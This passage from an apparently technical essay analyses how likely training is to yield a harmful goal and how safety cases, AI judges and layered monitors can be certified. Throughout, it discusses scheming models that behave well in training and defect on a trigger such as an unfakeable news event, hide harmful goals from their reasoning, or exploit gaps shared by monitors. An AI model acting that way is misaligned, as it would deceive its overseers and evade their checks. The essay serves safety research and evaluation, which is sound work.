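If *v* is 2^−20 and *w* is 2^−30, this comes to about 1,000. The commenter accepted the calculation but gave a significant probability to *v*/*w* being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean about 10³⁰ questions. He also pointed out that efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, and that comparing *v*/*w* hypotheses could multiply the computation needed for every prediction. Waiting for an answer may also be unsafe if many systems stop at the same moment.

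The ratio could be large because the true hypothesis may need many bits to specify which part of the world the predictor is seeing. A hypothesis about schemers who simulate important decisions could avoid some of those bits. Kosoy suggested a prior that penalizes this part of the description less. The commenter thought that a hypothesis could abuse the smaller penalty, and that any remaining gap in the prior might be exploitable. Kosoy doubted that most gaps would help an attacker. They did not settle the question, and the ratio remains an assumption in every theorem of this kind.

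Realizability, meaning that the prior includes the truth, is a separate assumption, and a large computer doesn't guarantee it. Cohen's post notes that an imitator can at least be bigger than the person it models, which avoids the problem of a predictor that has to model a world that includes itself. If the prior doesn't include the truth, Bengio and colleagues show that with i.i.d. data the posterior settles on the theories closest to it. Those theories may be closest on average but still wrong about the rare case that matters. If no theory on the list predicts harm from deleting a file while the log is down, the guardrail will allow the deletion because the highest predicted harm will be low.

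A company could try to guarantee realizability by training its system entirely in artificial environments drawn at random from the prior. If the real world were one more draw, the system would have no way to tell when training ended. But useful systems learn from real text, which contains dates and news. A deceptive system could wait for an event that training can't fake, such as someone publishing the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a code-breaking challenge. A system that never sees the real world during training would lack this clue, but it might also be too weak to compete.

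### How far gradient training is from exact Bayes

These guarantees apply to predictors that average over all the hypotheses, whereas gradient training produces a single set of network weights. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses with equal prior weight, and each of the 1,023 false ones makes one mistake, all at different moments. A predictor that averages over all of them loses 10 bits in total. A predictor that always follows one surviving hypothesis could choose the next one to fail every time and make 1,023 confident mistakes. According to Cohen and colleagues, error bounds typically grow as log(1/*w*) for full Bayesian prediction and as 1/*w* for following the single most probable hypothesis.

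The company also can't tell from a single network that another rule fits the data equally well. It might find out by training many networks, but unlikely rules take many samples to find. If *always-ask* has a million times the weight of *ask-when-logged*, the company would have to draw about a million networks from the exact posterior to expect one that follows *ask-when-logged*. It is disputed whether gradient descent draws networks in anything like these proportions, as the discussion of Skalse's post showed.

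The bounds also require the predictor to keep learning from every label. The imitator learns only from the demonstrator's answers, but it can always ask for more. The bounds no longer apply if a company freezes its model after training. Suppose a frozen network has seen only logged sessions and predicts the administrator's behaviour by *ask-when-logged*, although she always asks. If the log is down in 1% of ten million sessions, the network is wrong 100,000 times. An exact Bayesian predictor choosing between the two rules would correct itself after the first error.

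Bengio hopes to close the gap with neural networks trained to estimate Bayesian posteriors. He writes that, with enough computing power, these estimates can converge to the true posterior without unlimited data. If so, more powerful computers would make the guardrail safer. For now, the guardrail would need a network that estimates each theory's weight and a search for the most alarming of the serious theories, fast enough to run before every action. Bengio and colleagues say that finding the list of serious theories is much harder than estimating the posterior alone.

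δ does not include errors in these estimates. If the network wrongly gives the payroll theory a weight of one in a billion, the theory drops off the serious list and the agent deletes the folder, although the theorem is still true of the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for such errors. They also ask how to stop the agent that proposes the actions from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate. An agent that found them would favour actions whose risk the network underestimates, so a low average error would not be enough.

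## Estimating the probability that training produced a harmful goal

An exact Bayesian predictor keeps every surviving hypothesis in play, but a company that trains a network ends up with one model and may want to know how likely training was to produce a harmful one. PAC-Bayes bounds leave this question out. The file-server example simply assumed a figure, 0.2, for the chance that training produces *ask-when-logged*. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate such a figure:

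posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the data under the harmful rule ÷ probability of the data under the benign rule).

If both rules behave identically on every training example, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the data don't change the odds. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about functions that fit a training set perfectly, where only the prior makes one more probable than another. The prior now has to describe what training tends to produce, whereas in a PAC-Bayes bound it only had to divide up δ.

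### A margin of twenty bits

If training drew models with probability proportional to 2^−length, a harmful rule that took *b* more bits to describe than the benign one would be 2^*b* times less likely. The table compares this factor with the effect of the same *b* bits on a PAC-Bayes limit computed from a million clean examples.

| Extra bits in the harmful rule | Added to the PAC-Bayes limit | Odds against the harmful rule |
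|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000007 | 2 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.000014 | a million to 1 |
| 50 | 0.000035 | 10¹⁵ to 1 |
| 300 | 0.0002 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ to 1 |

The model that does harm on a one-in-a-billion trigger was 300 bits longer than its clean twin. That difference barely changed its certificate, but it would be decisive in this estimate. To get the chance of a harmful goal below one in a million, the company would need a margin of only 20 bits, the information in two and a half characters of plain text. *Ask-when-logged*, with its 20-bit condition, would just meet that requirement.

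If the company overestimates the harmful rule's length by 20 bits, its PAC-Bayes limit barely changes, but its odds are wrong by a factor of about a million, because each bit doubles the error. A PAC-Bayes bound with a bad prior is looser but still valid, while this calculation gives a false probability, and nothing in the training data will reveal the error.

The calculation also assumes that the rules have exactly the same training loss. If the loss is measured in bits, as it is for language models, an advantage of 0.0001 bits per example adds up to 100 bits of evidence over a million examples, five times the margin. A model that spends some of its capacity working out whether anyone is watching might do slightly worse than an honest one, while a model that has learned to please the scorer might do slightly better.

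### Is the harmful goal longer?

The best-developed argument that harmful goals have shorter descriptions concerns schemers, which are models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Nearly any long-term goal could give a model a reason to do this, so training could produce whichever of those goals is simplest. A model that behaves well because it shares its developers' goals needs a more specific goal.

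In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith examines this argument and tries to estimate the size of the schemer's advantage. He first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 such concepts, honesty takes about a million parameters. But a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to fake it, so both models need those parameters. The models differ only in which concept they pursue. If there are 2^50 concepts to choose from, an efficient code can specify one in 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, aiming at the developers' goal takes at most about 50 parameters more than aiming at the simplest alternative.

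Carlsmith concludes that the schemer's advantage is probably very small, since 50 parameters are one twenty-billionth of the model. That is a tiny share of capacity, but if training drew models in proportion to 2^−length, 50 bits would favour the schemer by about 10¹⁵ to 1. Carlsmith doesn't assume this, so his conclusion is consistent. A company that does assume it to claim odds of 2^−300 against one harmful rule has to accept equally extreme odds in favour of another when the difference in length is reversed.

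Carlsmith describes a prediction that casts doubt on the exponential premise. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, it should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever they were trained on. An agent trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen, if that were the easiest goal to represent. He is sceptical of this prediction, and most accounts of schemers give them goals connected to their training in some way.

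There are also reasons to think scheming takes extra bits. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to reason about when to behave and when to defect, which may need its own parameters. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) adds that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. On this view, *always-ask* has an advantage over *ask-when-logged* however either rule is worded. One commenter on the essay replied that anyone worried about powerful AI is already assuming a system that can plan and deceive, so the scheming and non-scheming models both need the bits for those abilities, and these bits cancel in the comparison.

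A broadly harmful rule can be shorter than a narrow one, for the same reason that *always-ask* is shorter than *ask-when-logged*. Suppose the company fine-tunes its agent on sessions about printer folders in which, through an oversight, the agent never needed permission. "Don't ask about printer folders" and "don't ask" both fit these sessions, but "don't ask" takes fewer bits because it doesn't describe the folders. Unless the company mixes in other sessions, a bias towards short rules favours "don't ask", which does more harm. Similarly, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

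Another case came up in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. That goal is harmless, but nobody intended it, and it looks simpler than collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to collect it. It learned none of the countless odd rules that would also have fitted the altered episodes. So the bias towards simple rules produced the wrong goal at first, and the right one once the data was slightly better. But the researchers had to know what to vary, just as the file-server company has to think of switching off the log.

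### Counting goals, functions and weights

Carlsmith sets out a related argument based on the number of harmful goals instead of the length of each one. According to this argument, a model that gets high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, while a very wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme and get the same reward. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the models that do well in training, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

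Carlsmith doesn't rely on this strict version, because it only works if training is equally likely to pick each model. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob might prefer Mexican food, we can't infer much from the number of restaurants. Carlsmith is moved by a version he calls hazy and unprincipled, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think that training avoids them.

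Training might eliminate scheming goals even if they vastly outnumber the others. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have a million steps. This works only if schemers do at least slightly worse at something that training rewards. In logged sessions, *ask-when-logged* and *always-ask* earn exactly the same reward, so another 100 steps on those sessions would provide no evidence against either.

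Belrose and Pope reject every version of the argument and use a parody to show why. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets all 992 right can give any answers to the rest, so almost every such function fails on new problems. The share that gets more than half of the new problems right was too small for their software to compute. If counting functions were a good guide, the network should have failed on new sums, but networks trained this way do generalize.

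"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" argues that these arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. The principle's answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, if we treat every angle at which a die could come to rest as equally likely, we would expect it to usually land on an edge or corner, which almost never happens. The paper concludes that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is very low, perhaps 0.1% or less.

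The parody is a convincing objection to counting functions. Several people who use counting arguments replied that they count settings of the weights, and that far more settings produce a simple function than a complex one. Suppose a network has 1,100 bits of weights. If a rule for addition needs 1,000 of those bits, the other 100 are free, so 2^100 settings produce it. If a rule that memorizes the examples needs 1,080 bits, only 20 are free, so 2^20 settings produce it. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. It also turns the counting argument into the simplicity argument, because each bit cut from a rule's description doubles the number of settings that produce it.

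Once both sides accept this, they disagree about the empirical question of how much of the space of weights is occupied by models that behave well in training and harmfully elsewhere. One commenter thought that harmful generalizations would vastly outweigh good ones under any reasonable weighting. Another asked why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out image classifiers and helpful chatbots, which work because networks so often generalize as people hope. Both relied on intuition about the weighting because they had no measured volumes.

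The 0.1% is also a judgement. The failure of a counting argument removes one reason to expect schemers, but it doesn't show that they are rare. Even 0.1% corresponds to a margin of only 10 bits, which would leave the risk at a thousand times the one-in-a-million target.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a goal stored separately from the rest of its machinery. They think "goal" is a label people put on patterns of behaviour. The posterior odds can still be used if they are right, because a company can define the harmful models by what they would do, such as deleting files without permission when the log is down. But their view undermines estimates like Carlsmith's 50 bits, which compare two models identical except for the contents of a "goal slot". Carlsmith himself advises against relying on that picture.

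### When harmful rules share the margin

Suppose there are 2^*N* harmful rules, each *N* bits longer than the benign one. Each has 2^−*N* times the benign rule's weight, so together they have the same weight as the benign rule, and training is as likely to produce one of them as the benign rule. About a million harmful rules are therefore enough to offset a 20-bit difference in length.

This can easily happen, because most of the extra bits in a harmful rule may only specify which harmful rule it is. The 20 bits in *ask-when-logged* specify a condition under which the agent stops asking. Other 20-bit strings would specify other conditions, such as the backup server being offline or the administrator being on leave. The company doesn't care which of them its agent has learned, so it needs the total weight of all the clauses that would do harm and never came up in training.

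Kraft's inequality limits that total, but not by much. The code that encoded the safety judge's 80-bit adaptor in 91 bits gives any particular 20-bit string a weight of 2^−29, or about one in 500 million. But there are so many long strings that those of 20 bits or more together have 21% of the total weight.

Suppose this code describes every rule as *always-ask* plus a clause, which may do nothing, and that training has eliminated every harmful clause shorter than 20 bits. Suppose also that harmful clauses make up a thousandth of the total weight of clauses of 20 bits or more. The chance of a harmful rule is then at least 0.00021, more than 200 times the company's target, even though each harmful rule has a probability below one in 500 million. The thousandth is invented, and the result is proportional to it. To replace it with a real figure, the company would need to know what share of long,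 untested clauses would do harm.

The 300-bit penalty shrinks in the same way. The 2^−300 was the relative probability of one model with one particular trigger and one particular response to it, and specifying the trigger and the response took all 300 bits. Summing over every possible trigger and every harmful response could cancel nearly all of the penalty.

### Whose bits?

Description lengths also depend on the programming language used. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates one into the other. Theorists often ignore this constant because it doesn't grow with the size of the model. Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him when ignoring it is safe, and mentions arguments about scheming as an example.

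A 20-bit difference in description length is too small to show which of two rules is more probable, because switching to another description language could reverse it. Even a very compact translator between the languages might take up a kilobyte, which is 8,000 bits. Making a rule's description 8,000 bits longer would raise a PAC-Bayes bound from a million clean examples by about 0.006. But odds based on 2^−length could change by a factor of up to 2^16,000, because one rule's description could become 8,000 bits longer while the other's became 8,000 bits shorter.

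Much smaller differences could reverse the answer. A language could have a built-in command, "ask", that first checks whether the log is running and does nothing if it isn't. In this language, *ask-when-logged* is a single command, while *always-ask* needs another instruction to override the check, so the harmful rule is now the shorter one. Both languages describe the same two rules, and the company's training sessions provide no reason to prefer either language.

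The natural solution is to use the network itself as the language. Its weights are a kind of code, and the share of weight settings that produce a function acts as the function's prior probability. A theorem known as the Levin bound limits the probability that random weights produce a function *f* to at most 2^(−*K*(*f*) + *c*), where *K*(*f*) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *f*. This bound has the same unknown constant as before, and it is only an upper limit. To show that a harmful function is less likely than a benign one, the company would also need a lower limit for the benign one.

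Carlsmith suspects that the theorem is close to trivial, because a code built from any distribution gives short descriptions to whatever that distribution makes probable. He is more interested in the experiments, where researchers measured the complexity of functions with a standard compression method, independently of the network, and found that random weights produce simple functions more often than complicated ones.

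### Does training sample in proportion to volume?

The company also needs evidence that gradient descent produces functions in roughly the same proportions as randomly sampling the weights does. Mingard and colleagues tested this on small networks. They trained the same network between 10,000 and a million times, starting from new random weights each time and stopping as soon as it classified every training example correctly. They identified each trained network by the yes-or-no labels it gave to a set of test examples, and counted how often each pattern of labels appeared.

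They then estimated how often each pattern would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only those that fitted the training data. No computer could do this by brute force, so they used Gaussian processes, which exactly describe the behaviour of random networks with infinitely wide layers.

The two probabilities were close for several types of network and several variants of gradient descent, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data. The estimated probabilities of patterns that fitted the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Training mostly found the few most probable patterns, which had low error and low complexity. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias towards simple functions comes mainly from the network's architecture, and that gradient descent has only second-order effects. The choice of optimizer and the batch size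 made small but measurable differences.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes a simpler experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2022) that supports the same conclusion. One of its methods, "Guess & Check", draws random weights until a set fits the training data. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

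This is good evidence that training roughly follows volume for the functions it usually finds, but the one-in-a-million question is about functions it almost never finds. A function with a probability of 2^−20 would turn up about once in a million runs, so even the largest of these experiments could only just reach the company's margin. If random sampling would produce some harmful function once in a billion draws, but gradient descent produces it once in ten million runs, the volume estimate is too low by a factor of 100, or nearly 7 bits. A million training runs would still have a 90% chance of never producing that function.

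Some of the comparisons also leave out the worst mismatches. For networks trained on squared error, Mingard and colleagues compared the two probabilities only for functions that both methods found, which excludes any function that training found but random sampling never did. They avoided this problem for their other loss function by calculating the random-sampling probability of whatever function training produced.

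The experiments also don't distinguish between models like *always-ask* and *ask-when-logged*. They count two networks as the same function if they agree on every test example, even if they behave differently on other inputs. If every test session had a running log, the method would put both rules in one group and give only the group's total probability, not each rule's share.

Scherlis and Belrose are sympathetic to the idea that volume explains generalization, but they think its strongest form, in which training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false. Gradient descent shrinks differences along steep directions exponentially faster than along flat ones, so it doesn't spread trained networks within a low-loss region as Bayes' rule would. They propose instead that the share of trained networks that end up in each region is proportional to the region's total prior probability.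 They also suggest that optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the steps for each weight, partly undo the architecture's bias toward simple functions. If so, the odds of a harmful goal would depend on the optimizer as well as the network.

Skalse, who reported the experiments with repeated training with three co-authors, concedes that learning theory provides little information about behaviour outside the training distribution. When the data don't settle which rule a network has learned, the theory implies that the answer depends on the prior. But we can't use the theory to work out which rule is more probable under the prior without measuring the network's own bias on exactly the inputs that training left out.

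### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose tried to measure how likely random initial weights are to land near a trained network and behave like it. They start at the trained weights, pick a random direction, and find how far they can move before the average KL divergence between the original network's predictions and the altered network's exceeds 0.01 nats. They repeat this in many directions to estimate the size of the surrounding region.

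For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability was one in 10^360,000,000, or 2 to the power of minus 1.2 billion, so "Guess & Check" would need about 10^360,000,000 attempts to find the trained network. The estimate amounts to nearly 39 bits for each of the model's roughly 31 million parameters, more than the 32 bits needed to store a parameter at full precision. So either the true volume is much larger than the estimate, or the initial distribution is a very inefficient code for trained networks.

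The estimate may well be too small, because the region is much longer in some directions than in others and a randomly chosen direction nearly always hits one of the close sides. Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions extends 10 units in half of them and 1 unit in the other half. It has the same volume as a sphere with a radius of about 3.2, but the distance to its edge in a typical random direction is about 1.4, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 2^1,170.

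In real networks, the simple method is usually wrong by millions of orders of magnitude, or millions of bits. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by sampling flatter directions more often, using records that the Adam optimizer already keeps to identify them. This raised the estimates greatly, and higher estimates are almost certainly closer to the truth because the method very rarely overestimates by much. But Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close the estimates are. The longest sampled direction also tends to dominate the final figure, so the figure could change if another sample found a longer one.

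The company only needs the ratio between two volumes, so errors that affect both networks equally would cancel. But in a space of 31 million dimensions, volume grows as the 31-millionth power of the radius, so an error of one part in a million in one network's effective radius changes the ratio by about 45 bits. To get within 20 bits, the company would have to measure that radius to better than one part in two million.

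The region around a clean network can also include harmful ones, because two networks count as similar if their predictions are close on average over a sample of text. For Pythia, the sample was 20 passages with 10,926 tokens in total. A network that does harm only on a one-in-a-billion trigger would almost certainly behave identically to the clean network on all of them. The region's volume doesn't show what share of it the harmful networks take up.

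The method did detect one kind of hidden fault. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier on CIFAR10 normally, and another with an extra term that rewarded it for doing badly on a separate set of "poison" images. Both did well on the ordinary training images. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, which suggests that it had learned something more complicated. The difference appeared even when they measured volume using only training images on which the two networks behaved alike.

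The researchers hope that methods like this will eventually help to find backdoors and scheming, and this result is encouraging because the method doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger. However, the experiment compared two networks whose histories the researchers knew, and for much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume. A company with a single network has no clean one to compare it with. A network may also need far more information to fail on a whole set of images than to make one harmful exception, and a short harmful rule, such as "keep the log looking clean", could have a larger volume than the intended rule.

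Scherlis and Belrose suggest that future work develop a more direct method, which would estimate the share of possible starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. This share would be almost exactly the probability the company wants, and estimating it wouldn't require training to follow volume. Without such a method, the company would have to estimate the share by training from many random starts. To show that fewer than one run in a million ends in a harmful goal, it would need about 3 million runs without one, and a way to check each resulting model for a harmful goal.

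## What a safety case may rest on such a bound

Nobody can yet calculate a trustworthy probability that training gave a model a harmful goal, but a company can calculate a limit on the error rate of a component, such as a judge that checks the model's outputs. It may want to cite that limit in arguing that its system is safe. How much the limit can support depends on its place in the argument.

### How a safety case is built

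The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives an early account of how to write one for advanced AI. There, the developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below a threshold, for example 0.1%.

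The developer first describes the whole system and its setting, then replaces "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the server. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, and argues that no part alone is likely to cause one of those outcomes. Finally, it considers harm that could arise when the parts interact. A chart links the claims to their evidence, and the developer can attach a probability to each claim.

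Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments in a safety case by whether they claim that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. A judge that blocks harmful outputs is a safeguard. Arguments about safeguards assume that some models and users will use their best strategy for causing harm, so a red team has to look for ways around the judge. A bound on average error supports only the weaker claim that the judge does well on ordinary traffic.

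Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for AI rely too heavily on evidence gathered after development. Aircraft engineers support a claim that a plane is safe with design decisions made throughout its development, as well as test results. A certificate computed after training is evidence gathered after development. Feakins and colleagues also criticize charts that attach evidence to a claim with no argument in between. Placing a judge's certificate directly under the claim "harmful answers do not reach users" would be that mistake.

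In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. They call for live monitoring that catches nearly all misaligned actions (high recall).

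Reinforcement learning would invalidate a PAC-Bayes certificate for such a monitor almost immediately, because it keeps changing the weights of the model being monitored. The bound is easier to use after training has finished.

### One judge, worked through

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on Alpaca-7B, and a judge reads every answer before the user sees it. The judge is Qwen3Guard 8B with the small adaptor that had the lowest error limit on BeaverTails. Suppose also that the company's users ask the same kinds of questions as the BeaverTails prompts, so that the limit in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* applies. The safety case would then record the following.

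| Item | What the company records | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The judge's verdict differs from the human label on at most 16.9% of answers (δ = 0.05) | A definition of error chosen after seeing the results |
| Distribution | Alpaca-7B's answers to prompts from this source, with fixed settings and system prompt | A new model version, a new system prompt or a different mix of users |
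| Labels | Human verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe", covering 14 kinds of hazard | Harm of another kind, or harm that labellers can't see in the answer |
| Sample | 300,567 labelled answers, used for both training and certification | Answers that were in the base model's training data, or that are not independent |
| Code | Two bits per layer, a shared 16-bit scale, the random seed and the choice of configuration | A code chosen after seeing the sample |
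| Deployed file | The rounded adaptor on the unchanged base model | A switch to the unrounded adaptor or a new base model |

The company can check some of these conditions automatically, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights and system prompt whenever the service starts. Others require someone to examine the data. Suppose the answers came from only 10,000 prompts, with about 30 answers to each, and the judge was either right about every answer to a prompt or wrong about every one. The sample would then provide only as much information as about 10,000 independent examples, and the limit would be roughly 21%.

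How researchers clean their data also affects what a certificate covers. For Egida and Aegis, they dropped prompts longer than 5,000 characters and responses longer than 10,000. A company relying on either certificate would have to block longer exchanges or send them to a person. Otherwise, an attacker could leave the certified distribution by padding a request.

Even if every condition holds, 16.9% limits only the judge's misses and false alarms combined, as a share of all answers. The judge could miss a larger share of the harmful answers. If half of the answers are harmful, it could miss up to 34% of the harmful ones. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, it could miss every one of them, because those misses would add only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate.

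The company should therefore certify the miss rate. It can keep only the harmful examples and count a loss of 1 whenever the judge approves one. If 150,000 of the examples were harmful and the judge missed 15% of them, the same formula would limit the miss rate to just over 16%. This limit doesn't depend on how common harmful answers are, but it does depend on which kinds the sample contains.

### What the company may claim

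With a certificate for the miss rate, the company could write: "When the chatbot gives a harmful answer of a kind our labellers recognize, the judge approves it less than 17% of the time, as long as harmful answers in use resemble those in our sample." The company should add that the method would give a false limit for up to one sample in twenty.

The certificate alone does not limit how often the chatbot gives harmful answers, but the company can combine it with the judge's flag rate to get a limit. If the judge flags 0.1% of answers over a long period and misses at most 17% of the harmful ones, the harm rate is at most 0.001/0.83, or about 0.12%, apart from sampling error in the flag rate. This is far more useful than the limit from the overall error rate, which is the flag rate plus 16.9 percentage points.

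Neither certificate supports a claim about the chatbot's goals. The bits in the complexity term describe the judge's adaptor, and no part of the calculation measures the chatbot. A chatbot that acted on a harmful goal only after a signal absent from the sample could get the same certificate as a harmless one. Once it acted, its harmful answers might look nothing like those in the sample, in which case the limit on the miss rate would no longer apply.

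### The weakest premise

A calculated risk is the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound, and use a basic rule of probability:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

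This kind of doubt hardly affects the judge's 16.9% limit, since a 1% chance that an assumption is false raises it to 17.7% at most. But suppose the company has collected the tens of millions of clean examples it would need to certify an adaptor at one in a million, and a reviewer is 99% sure that deployment matches the sample. If the reviewer knows nothing about the risk when it doesn't match, the overall limit is about one in a hundred. More examples from the same source can't lower that limit, because the reviewer knows only that the overall risk is at most the bound plus the probability that an assumption fails.

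To report a limit of one in a million, the company needs another argument for the remaining 1%. It could certify a limit of one in two million, then show that the chance of harm is at most one in 20,000 even if deployment doesn't match the sample. Since 1% of one in 20,000 is also one in two million, the total is one in a million. For the file-server agent, the second argument might be that it has no access to the backups, so none of its deletions is permanent. The company would then have to be almost certain that the access settings are correct, because even a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake would be too high.

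Ord and colleagues judge whether an argument is sound by asking whether its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. For a compression bound, the theory is the theorem, the model is the assumption that the sample and labels represent deployment, and the calculation is done by the software that counts errors and bits. If we invent probabilities of 0.9999 for the theory, 0.99 for the model and 0.999 for the calculation, the argument is sound with probability 0.989. Most of the 1.1% of doubt comes from the model, so the reviewer should spend the most time on it.

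The calculation is also worth checking. Ord and colleagues consider one in a thousand a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake even in a simple calculation, partly because hospital studies imply dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases. They also mention a bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries that went unnoticed for nine years. A second team could recompute the certificate from the original files, but this wouldn't reduce the doubt about the sample.

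A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it can fail only for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.01%. Two certificates computed from one sample both assume that the sample represents deployment. If that assumption has a 1% chance of being false, agreement between the certificates does not reduce it.

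Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is tiny, almost any alternative is higher, though an error in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case in which a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that confident in a chain of reasoning, so the chance of a flaw in the argument matters far more than the calculated figure.

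### Combining several layers

After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as models gain wider access. Multiplying the failure rates of several layers can produce a very small number, but that number may understate the risk.

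The correct rule for two layers is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails).

Multiplying failure rates from separate tests uses the second layer's average failure rate instead of its failure rate on the cases that got past the first layer. That gives the right answer only if the second layer does no worse than usual on those cases.

Multiplying monitors' miss rates can greatly understate how often they all miss the same harmful action. Suppose 2% of harmful actions are hard to recognize, and each of two monitors misses 40% of those and 0.2% of the rest. Each monitor then misses about 1% of harmful actions overall, and the product of their miss rates is about one in 10,000. But even if their errors are independent within each group, 0.32% of harmful actions get past both monitors, about 32 times the product. With a third such monitor, the product falls to about one in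 a million, but about 0.13% of harmful actions, or 1,300 in a million, still get past all three.

If the company knows nothing about how the failures are related, the only safe limit is the failure rate of the best single layer, which is 1% in this example no matter how many monitors the company adds.

There are good reasons to expect the layers to fail together. Monitors built from the same base model, or trained on the same labels, may share blind spots. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if its written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. If a model learned to pursue a harmful goal and leave it out of its reasoning, alignment would have failed and monitoring would be weaker too. As with the agent and judge discussed earlier, a model with a harmful goal can also search for actions that every layer misses.

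To justify multiplying the two monitors' miss rates, the company can test the second monitor on harmful actions that the first has approved. Suppose a red team collects 300 such actions and the second monitor catches all of them. Its miss rate on such actions is then below 1% with 95% confidence. If the first monitor's miss rate is also at most 1%, at most one in 10,000 of the red team's attacks should get past both. The chance that this combined limit is wrong is at most the sum of the chances that each separate limit is wrong. The company must still argue that real attacks will resemble the red team's.

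### Questions for a reviewer

Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" setting out how the system could fail, for evaluators to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines similarly require another team member to look for flaws in the case and write a dissent, and the training team must respond. Anyone writing such a dissent about a PAC-Bayes or compression bound could start with these questions.

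| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| When did the team fix the prior, the base model and the judge's instructions? | It kept whichever version scored best on the sample and added no bits for the choice |
| Is the certified model the one in use? | The team certified a compressed stand-in and deployed the original |
| What does δ mean? | "There is a 5% chance of harm" |
| Could the labellers have recognized the harm? | They saw the agent's command but not what the owner had agreed to |
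| Which mistakes does the number count? | The team presents an overall error rate as a miss rate |
| Are the examples independent? | The sample has thousands of answers to a few hundred prompts |
| What limit would a plain held-out test give? | Nobody has worked it out |
| Which premise is least certain? | The final risk figure is smaller than the doubt about that premise |
| How did the team combine the layers? | It multiplied failure rates from separate tests |
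| What does the case conclude about goals? | It treats the judge's short description as evidence about the watched model |
| Who withdraws the certificate after a change? | Nobody has that job |

A certificate looks the same whether or not the labels are right, so the question about labellers is easy to overlook. Egida's labels come from a majority vote of five people. If each person independently made a mistake 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if none of them could recognise a response as harmful, all five would call it safe, and a judge that agreed with them would be scored as correct.

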